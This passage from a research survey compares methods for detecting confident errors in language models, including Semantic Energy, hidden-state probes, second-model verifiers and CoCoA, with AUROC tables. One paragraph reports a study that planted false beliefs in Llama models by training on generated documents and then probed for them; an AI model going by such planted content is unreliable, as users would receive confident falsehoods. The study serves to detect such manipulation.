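A lower score means less uncertainty. If five samples all agree and their average logit is 20, the score is −20. If their average logit is 15, the score is −15, so the second answer counts as more uncertain even though semantic entropy is zero in both cases. If only three of the five samples belong to a group with an average logit of 20, the group's score is −12.

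| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese questions | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese questions | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

When all samples agree, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so Semantic Energy does add information. But Ma and colleagues compare it with only one baseline from outside the method, semantic entropy. Ordinary token probabilities can also differ between two questions on which every sample agrees. Without a comparison with average log-probability, we can't tell whether the improvement comes from the information the softmax discards.

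Ma and colleagues also claim that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty, while their method captures epistemic uncertainty. Their derivation starts with an average over all plausible parameter settings but then replaces it with the one available model, so the score doesn't measure disagreement between settings. Their experiments measure whether answers are wrong, which doesn't establish why the model was uncertain.

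A deeper problem is that training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. The training loss depends only on probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. Suppose we subtract 30 from every logit in the example with an average of 20. The group containing all five samples now scores 10, and the group with three of five scores 6. The smaller group now looks more reliable, though the model would write the same text.

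Ma and colleagues concede that logits aren't strictly energies and behave like them only because of how networks are initialized and regularized. The level of the logits may therefore help predict errors in particular models, but the theory doesn't show that it measures missing knowledge.

### Errors a model could recognize and false beliefs

Whether a repeated error comes with signs of uncertainty depends on its cause. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors by how much the model relied on the subject of the question. They blocked attention from the words naming the subject and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called an error associated if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it changed less. A model that makes an associated error, such as saying Barack Obama was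 born in Chicago, may be drawing on his real connection to the city. An unassociated error might be a guess at the birthplace of someone the model has no information about.

The questions were about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers on LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
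| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information, and much less whether that information is true. The way they sorted the errors may exaggerate the difference, because blocking the subject usually changes a confident prediction more than a vague one, so the associated group probably contains more of the confident errors. Still, a probe scores 0.69 where answer probability scores 0.49, so the hidden states contain some information that the probability doesn't.

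Strong associations can cause confident errors even if the training data contain no false statements. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people whose surnames predicted attributes such as birth city. They trained small models on some of the profiles and asked about people the models had never seen. As the link between surname and attribute grew stronger, perplexity, entropy and linear probes all became worse at detecting errors.

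Even a perfectly calibrated model can make such an error. Suppose 90 percent of people with a given surname were born in the same city, and the rest were each born in a city picked at random from 100. For a new person with that surname, a calibrated model gives the usual city a probability of about 0.90. If each city is one token, sampling at temperature 0.5 raises that probability above 0.999, so nearly every set of 15 samples will agree, but the answer will be wrong for about one person in ten. In those cases the model has learned nothing false about the person, and it could in principle detect that its answer is a guess.

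Wang, Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. They measured association by how often the entities in a question and its answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Stronger association made GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 more confident and more consistent. On GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most detectors were barely better than chance when the association was strongest.

Other errors may rest on memorized details with little support from the rest of what the model has learned. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, try to detect them by adding random noise to the vectors of the question's tokens. Their method computes how the model's last layer would have to change to make the answer more probable, once for the original question and once for the noisy one. If these two gradients are $g$ and $g'$, the score is

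$$S = \|g\|\,\big(1 - \cos(g, g')\big)$$

A gradient of length 5 scores 0.5 if the noise leaves a cosine of 0.9, and 2.5 if the cosine falls to 0.5. On questions where a model's five samples largely agreed, the method's AUROC averaged 0.73 across two Llama models and three datasets, compared with 0.65 for effective rank and 0.64 for semantic entropy. This suggests that the method can detect some repeated errors. However, Liew and colleagues note that rare facts may also depend on memorization, so the method may flag them as errors. It may also miss common misconceptions, because many texts support them.

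If the training data consistently support a false belief, the model may contain no sign that it is false. Suppose every source gives 1912 as a person's year of birth. Training produces the same model whether the year is right or wrong, so the hidden states are identical and no probe can distinguish the two cases. Plausible parameter settings would also agree on 1912, so mutual information would be low. Under the definition Tomov and colleagues use, epistemic uncertainty would still be high if the year were wrong, because the model would be far from the truth.

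Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this case in *Believe It or Not*. They planted false beliefs in Llama models by training them on generated documents that treated a false statement as true, for example that cakes usually bake at 450°F. Probes trained to separate true from false statements of general knowledge classified most of the planted statements as true and the facts they replaced as false.

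The researchers then trained a linear probe on other planted claims, both true and false, to detect planted falsehoods. It detected most of them, including claims that contradicted basic science, but missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events. These were the most plausible claims, and the model had little or no knowledge that contradicted them. Detection doesn't necessarily show hidden disbelief, because the generated documents used unusually many words expressing surprise, which the probe may have learned to recognize.

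Many real misconceptions fall between these extremes, since the web contains both the error and its correction. That may be why correctness probes did fairly well on TruthfulQA even when semantic entropy was close to chance.

### Checking with a second model

If the first model has no reason to doubt an answer, a detector needs information from elsewhere. Tan and colleagues use a second language model as a verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe predicts from the verifier's hidden states whether the answer is wrong. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the error scores from the first model's probe and the verifier's probe, the combined score is

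$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_1 + \lambda\,s_2$$

They choose the weight $\lambda$ on validation data. The verifier only has to process the answer once and doesn't generate any text.

Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.807 to 0.864 with probes trained on the same dataset, and from 0.749 to 0.828 with probes trained on the other dataset. The gains on inconsistent errors were about half as large, at 0.028 and 0.035.

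The next table shows how the choice of verifier affected detection of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Weight on verifier ($\lambda$) | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

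With the largest verifiers, nearly all the useful information comes from the second model. At $\lambda = 1$, the detector does not use the first model's hidden states, so it no longer measures that model's uncertainty. The small Llama verifier is a better test of whether two models complement each other, because its probe is weaker than the first model's, yet combining the two probes gains 0.02.

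Tan and colleagues chose this approach because different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But the second model may still be wrong. In the data from Darshan and colleagues, LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 275 questions that Dream also answered. Dream was right on only 27 of them, repeated a wrong answer of its own on 67, and gave varying wrong answers on 181. A second model's uncertainty can thus reveal a problem even when that model can't correct the answer.

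The benefit shrinks when both models learned the same falsehood. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. This is consistent with Llama verifiers being slightly better than Qwen verifiers of similar size at checking Qwen's answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting differs from recalling facts, though, because an unexpected event makes even good forecasters wrong in the same direction.

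## How much each signal adds to the other

Probes on hidden states detect some wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample, so the two signals don't contain exactly the same information. To measure how much one adds to the other, researchers compare a detector that uses one signal with a detector that uses both. Effective rank can't show how much each contributes, because it combines the hidden states of several responses into a single number.

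### What each step of the computation discards

In the chain of quantities that Liang and colleagues describe, each one determines the next and each step loses information. The full chain starts one step before the hidden state, with the separate attention and feed-forward updates that add up to it:

$$\text{component updates} \to \text{hidden states} \to \text{token probabilities} \to \text{meanings}$$

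Updates of 3 and 1 have the same sum as updates of 2 and 2, so the hidden state doesn't show how much each component contributed.

Whether such a loss matters depends on what a method is trying to predict. If the target depends only on the token probabilities, then those probabilities, or anything earlier in the chain, are enough to predict it. But if two cases look the same at one step and have different targets, no method that starts from that step can tell them apart. For example, when a model gives the same answer in every sample, disagreement among samples can't show whether that answer is right.

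The ordering can therefore rule a signal out, but it can't guarantee that an earlier one will work, because even the component updates may contain no sign that a widely repeated falsehood is false.

The last step in the chain also needs more than a single hidden state. Suppose two prompts both make the model begin its answer with "The", with probability practically 1. After the first prompt it always names the same city, and after the second it names ten different cities equally often. The first-token distribution is the same in both cases, but the entropy over meanings is 0 for the first prompt and 2.30 for the second.

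The difference appears only when the model runs again for the later tokens, and those runs use the hidden states of the whole prompt at every layer. Liang and colleagues account for this by defining the last step over whole answers. So the ordering doesn't imply that a hidden state from one run gives more information about an answer's reliability than 20 samples do.

A probe may also be unable to use information that a hidden state contains. When a model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by $d$, the entropy is 0.69 when $d$ is 0 and about 0.04 when $d$ is 5 or −5. The final hidden state determines $d$, so it contains the information needed to compute the entropy. But a linear probe's output can only rise or only fall as $d$ increases, so it can't be high in the middle and low at both ends. Token entropy is computed later and contains less information than the hidden state,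 but it measures this uncertainty without any training. A probe trained on an earlier quantity has more information available, but it also has to learn to ignore more of it.

### Adding hidden states to sampled meanings

Liang and colleagues measured the usable information with two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA, PopQA (short questions about people, places and works) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). For every question they graded one greedy answer and drew 20 samples at temperature 1.

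They trained classifiers on increasingly large sets of features to predict whether the greedy answer was wrong. The smallest set had eight numbers about the sampled meanings, including semantic entropy and the size of the largest group. They then added ten numbers about the greedy answer's token probabilities, next the hidden state of its last token, and finally summaries of the component updates. They compressed the hidden state to 128 numbers for Qwen and 512 for Llama. The table gives AUROC.

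| Dataset | Model | Sampled meanings | Plus token probabilities | Plus hidden state | Plus component updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen, base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA | Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA | Qwen, base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
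| PopQA | Llama | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| MMLU | Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU | Qwen, base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU | Llama | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The instruction-tuned Qwen gained the most. On TriviaQA, its AUROC rose from 0.871 with sampled meanings alone to 0.908 with token probabilities and the hidden state added. Token probabilities account for 0.013 of that increase. On MMLU, it rose only from 0.796 to 0.807. For the other two models, the hidden state added at most 0.008 to the other features on any dataset. The samples already provided most of what these classifiers could learn about correctness.

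Every set of features contains all the previous ones, so the numbers should rise from left to right even if the theory were wrong. They fall in three places, by 0.003 to 0.005. Overfitting or chance must have caused those falls, and could just as easily cause a rise of the same size elsewhere in the table. No classifier had the hidden state without the samples, so the results don't show how much sampling adds to a probe.

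Liang and colleagues repeated the test after removing the questions on which the model's token probabilities were lowest. The remaining, more confident errors were harder for every classifier to detect, but on TriviaQA and PopQA the hidden state helped more than before. On MMLU, classifiers with fewer features sometimes did better than those with more. The results at the highest confidence levels are rough because few errors remain there.

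Two further checks examined the information that later steps discard. On TriviaQA, the samples expressed a single meaning in different words for 59 to 67 percent of the questions, depending on the model. This variation in wording was only weakly related to correctness, which supports ignoring it, as semantic entropy does. Liang and colleagues also split the hidden state into directions that strongly affect the output scores and directions that barely do. A probe on the weak directions alone predicted errors well, but adding those directions to the strong ones hardly improved the predictions.

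The second check makes it less likely that the hidden state's advantage comes from knowledge that is absent from the model's output. A simpler explanation is that ten summary numbers leave out most of the information in the token probabilities. For example, the hidden state identifies the subject of the question, which none of the 18 output features do. A classifier could use the subject to learn where the model does badly, as correctness probes may do. Testing this explanation requires a baseline that includes the text.

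### Adding hidden states to everything visible in the output

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built such a baseline. It combines five kinds of information:

- the answer itself, such as the letter chosen
- surface features such as length
- the text of the answer
- token scores and the agreement among repeated responses
- the text of the prompt

A logistic regression turns each kind of signal into an error score, and another logistic regression combines the five scores. To measure what hidden states add, Li and colleagues added a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden state, and recorded the change in AUROC. The five-score baseline already measures how consistent the repeated responses are, though not with semantic entropy.

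They used the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models from the experiment by Liang and colleagues, on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and writes its catalog identifier. An answer counts as wrong only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counts as correct. The other task consists of multiple-choice questions.

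| Task | Model | Output baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain from hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall | Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The hidden-state probe alone did much better on recall than on multiple choice, but it added far less to the baseline on recall. This was still true after Li and colleagues improved the probe for Qwen by turning each identifier into a separate sentence about whether it exists and reading the hidden state from that sentence. The change raised the probe's AUROC on recall from 0.944 to 0.978 when used alone, but raised its gain over the baseline only from 0.002 to 0.004.

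The type of probe mattered more on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network reduced Qwen's gain from 0.029 to 0.005, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. The hidden states and the baseline were the same in both cases, so the drop shows that a probe can fail to use information that is present in the hidden states.

Llama's gain from the hidden state on multiple choice is too high in the table because the baseline included only the text of the option that the model chose. Llama wrote a median of 886 characters per response, while Qwen usually answered with a single letter. After Li and colleagues added the whole response to the baseline, Llama's baseline improved from 0.747 to 0.769, and its gain from the hidden state fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen's gain barely changed.

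A much weaker baseline can make hidden states look far more valuable than they are. Li and colleagues removed the token scores and the agreement among responses from both detectors. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline dropped to 0.568, and the gain from the hidden state rose to 0.257, even though the detector with both signals got worse.

Conversely, in the same experiment, adding token scores and agreement to a detector that already used hidden states and text raised AUROC on multiple choice from 0.825 to 0.849 for Qwen and from 0.782 to 0.806 for Llama. On recall, the gains were 0.001 for Qwen and 0.003 for Llama. Token scores come from single responses, so sampling accounts for only part of these gains.

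### Why the gains appear on different kinds of question

Liang and colleagues found that hidden states helped on open-ended questions but hardly at all on multiple choice, while Li and colleagues found larger gains on multiple choice. AUROC's maximum of 1 explains much of the apparent conflict. Qwen's recall baseline was 0.989, so even a perfect detector could have added only 0.011.

One way to adjust for this is to divide each gain by the gap between the baseline and 1. A rise from 0.80 to 0.85, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. The table shows this adjusted gain from adding the hidden state to all the output features. For Li and colleagues' multiple-choice case, those features include the whole response.

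| Study and task | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, TriviaQA | 21% | 5% |
| Liang and colleagues, MMLU | 2% | under 1% |
| Li and colleagues, recall | 14% | 14% |
| Li and colleagues, multiple choice | 16% | 17% |

By this rough measure, Li and colleagues' two tasks benefited about equally. The recall baseline was so strong because of how they defined an error. A made-up identifier is wrong wherever it appears, and the same identifiers could occur in both the training and the test data. A classifier given only the identifier reached 0.983 for Qwen. In trivia, an answer such as "Paris" can be right for one question and wrong for another, so the answer alone is weak evidence of whether it is correct.

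Another of their tests supports this explanation. They divided the identifiers into five blocks and used each in turn as the test set, which made it harder to rely on remembered identifiers. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809, and the gain from the hidden state rose to 0.029, the same as on multiple choice. The new split also changed which answers counted as errors, so the two recall results aren't strictly comparable.

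The ceiling can't explain why the multiple-choice results differ, since their baselines were similar. Liang and colleagues attribute the small gains on MMLU to the format. When the answer is one of four letters, the probabilities of the letters are also the probabilities of the meanings, so samples and token probabilities provide nearly the same information. The hidden state can still contain more information, and in the cybersecurity questions it apparently did.

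The difference may come from the range of subjects the questions cover. MMLU spans 57 subjects, with about 50 questions on each, while the 1,750 cybersecurity questions all belong to one field. A probe is more likely to learn which topics a model handles badly when it sees many questions on each. Li and colleagues' baseline included the text of the questions only as counts of words and character sequences. A hidden state represents what a question is about much better than word counts do, so part of the remaining gain could come from this better representation rather than from a sign that the model is unsure. A baseline that used a separate language model to encode the text would help test this.

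### When the probe and the samples judge different things

In both of these studies, the model wrote the answer that the detectors had to judge. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) instead used answers that came with the datasets. The experiment covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and 400 items from each of four datasets. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000, while no sampling method exceeded 0.541.

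The probe and the sampling methods received different inputs. Each question came with a right answer and a wrong one, such as "Paris" and "Berlin" for the capital of France. The probe read the model's hidden state after the model had processed the supplied answer. The sampling methods received only the question, generated new answers, and measured how much those answers differed from one another.

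A score that depends only on the question can't do better than chance in this test. Suppose the samples give one question an uncertainty of 0.2 and another 0.9. Each question's right and wrong answers both get that question's score. Of the four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, one is in the correct order, one is in the wrong order and two are ties, so AUROC is exactly 0.5. A perfect measurement of semantic entropy would get the same result. Aiersilan acknowledges that the two kinds of method "answer different questions" and expects sampling to do better when the model's own answers are judged.

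The probes' scores are also weaker evidence about ordinary use than they seem. The model might never have written some of the wrong answers, so a probe can succeed by detecting text that the model would be unlikely to produce. The datasets may contain other clues. On HaluEval, where another language model wrote the false answers, a simple statistic from the first layer's attention reached 0.866 to 0.941. It measures how widely the answer's last token spreads its attention over the text. Aiersilan attributes the result to attention concentrating on the relevant passage when the passage supports the answer. But the statistic can also rise with the length of the text, so the result might partly reflect false answers being longer.

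Sampling can be used to judge a supplied answer if the score compares that answer with the samples. If nine of ten samples are "Paris", then "Paris" differs from one of them and "Berlin" differs from at least nine. A fair test would use a score of this kind, or at least include the probability that the model gives to the supplied answer.

### Multiplying confidence by disagreement

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, built a combined score around this comparison. CoCoA takes one answer $y_*$, usually the greedy one, and multiplies two numbers. One is an uncertainty score $u$ from the answer's own token probabilities, such as $-\ln p(y_*)$. The other is the answer's average dissimilarity to $M$ sampled answers:

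$$U(y_*) = u(y_*) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - s(y_*, y_i)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, which a separate model estimates for each pair of answers.

Suppose the greedy answer has a probability of 0.5, so $u$ is 0.69. Of ten samples, six mean the same as the greedy answer ($s = 1$), three are loosely related to it ($s = 0.2$) and one is unrelated ($s = 0$). The average dissimilarity is $(3 \cdot 0.8 + 1)/10 = 0.34$, and the score is $0.69 \cdot 0.34 \approx 0.24$. If the greedy answer's probability were 0.1 and the samples were unchanged, the score would be $2.30 \cdot 0.34 \approx 0.78$.

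Vashurin and colleagues motivate the formula with minimum Bayes risk, a rule from decision theory. They calculate the chosen answer's expected loss as if the right answer were drawn from the model's own distribution. If the loss is 1 whenever the two strings differ, the expected loss is $1 - p(y_*)$. If the loss is the dissimilarity between them, the expected loss is the average dissimilarity to the samples. CoCoA's loss is the product of $u$ and the dissimilarity. The framework accepts almost any loss, however, so it doesn't show that the two numbers should be multiplied, and the case for multiplying them rests on the experiments.

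Those experiments used base models. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (higher is better), averaged over TriviaQA, CoQA, MMLU and a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability alone | 0.409 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Dissimilarity to the samples alone | 0.437 | 0.471 | 0.494 |
| CoCoA | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
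| CoCoA Light | 0.449 | 0.503 | 0.492 |
| SAR | 0.414 | 0.462 | 0.481 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.439 |

CoCoA beat the better of its two parts by 0.014 to 0.034 on question answering, 0.031 to 0.050 on summarization, and 0.089 to 0.105 on translation. Evidence from short factual questions may therefore understate how much the two signals complement each other in other tasks.

Each part of CoCoA concerns the answer being evaluated. When Vashurin and colleagues replaced the second part with the average dissimilarity among all the samples, the results got worse. A question's samples can vary widely even when its greedy answer agrees with most of them, and the average over all pairs doesn't measure that agreement.

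Adding the two numbers also worked less well than multiplying them, perhaps partly because their scales differ. A long answer can easily have a $-\ln p$ of 20, while the dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the sum mostly reflects the answer's probability. In a product, multiplying $u$ by a constant changes every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

But multiplying the two signals gives up some protection against errors that the model repeats across samples. If every sample has the same meaning as the greedy answer and the similarity model gives each of them exactly 1, the score is 0 no matter how improbable the answer was. With similarities of 0.99, answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 would score 0.007 and 0.023. The less probable answer is then still ranked as more uncertain, but both scores are lower than that of nearly any answer on which the samples disagree.

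CoCoA Light avoids sampling for each new question by training a small neural network to predict the average dissimilarity from a middle layer's hidden states for the greedy answer. Training requires samples but no correctness labels, as with a semantic entropy probe. The predictions alone performed worse than real samples, with ratios of 0.390, 0.444 and 0.427 on the three models. Multiplying them by the answer's uncertainty score brought the ratios within 0.002 of full CoCoA on Llama, 0.006 on Mistral and 0.019 on Falcon. On these question-answering datasets, drawing new samples for each question therefore added little to the token probabilities and hidden states of one answer.

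*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that CoCoA may be too slow where response time is critical, but calls it a "strong upper bound" on what such methods can achieve with all available signals. That claim goes too far, because full CoCoA doesn't use hidden states, and both Liang and colleagues and Li and colleagues improved their detectors by adding them.

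Combining confidence with disagreement also doesn't show why a model is uncertain. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested CoCoA on AmbigQA, it was one of the six scores that were barely useful for identifying ambiguous questions.
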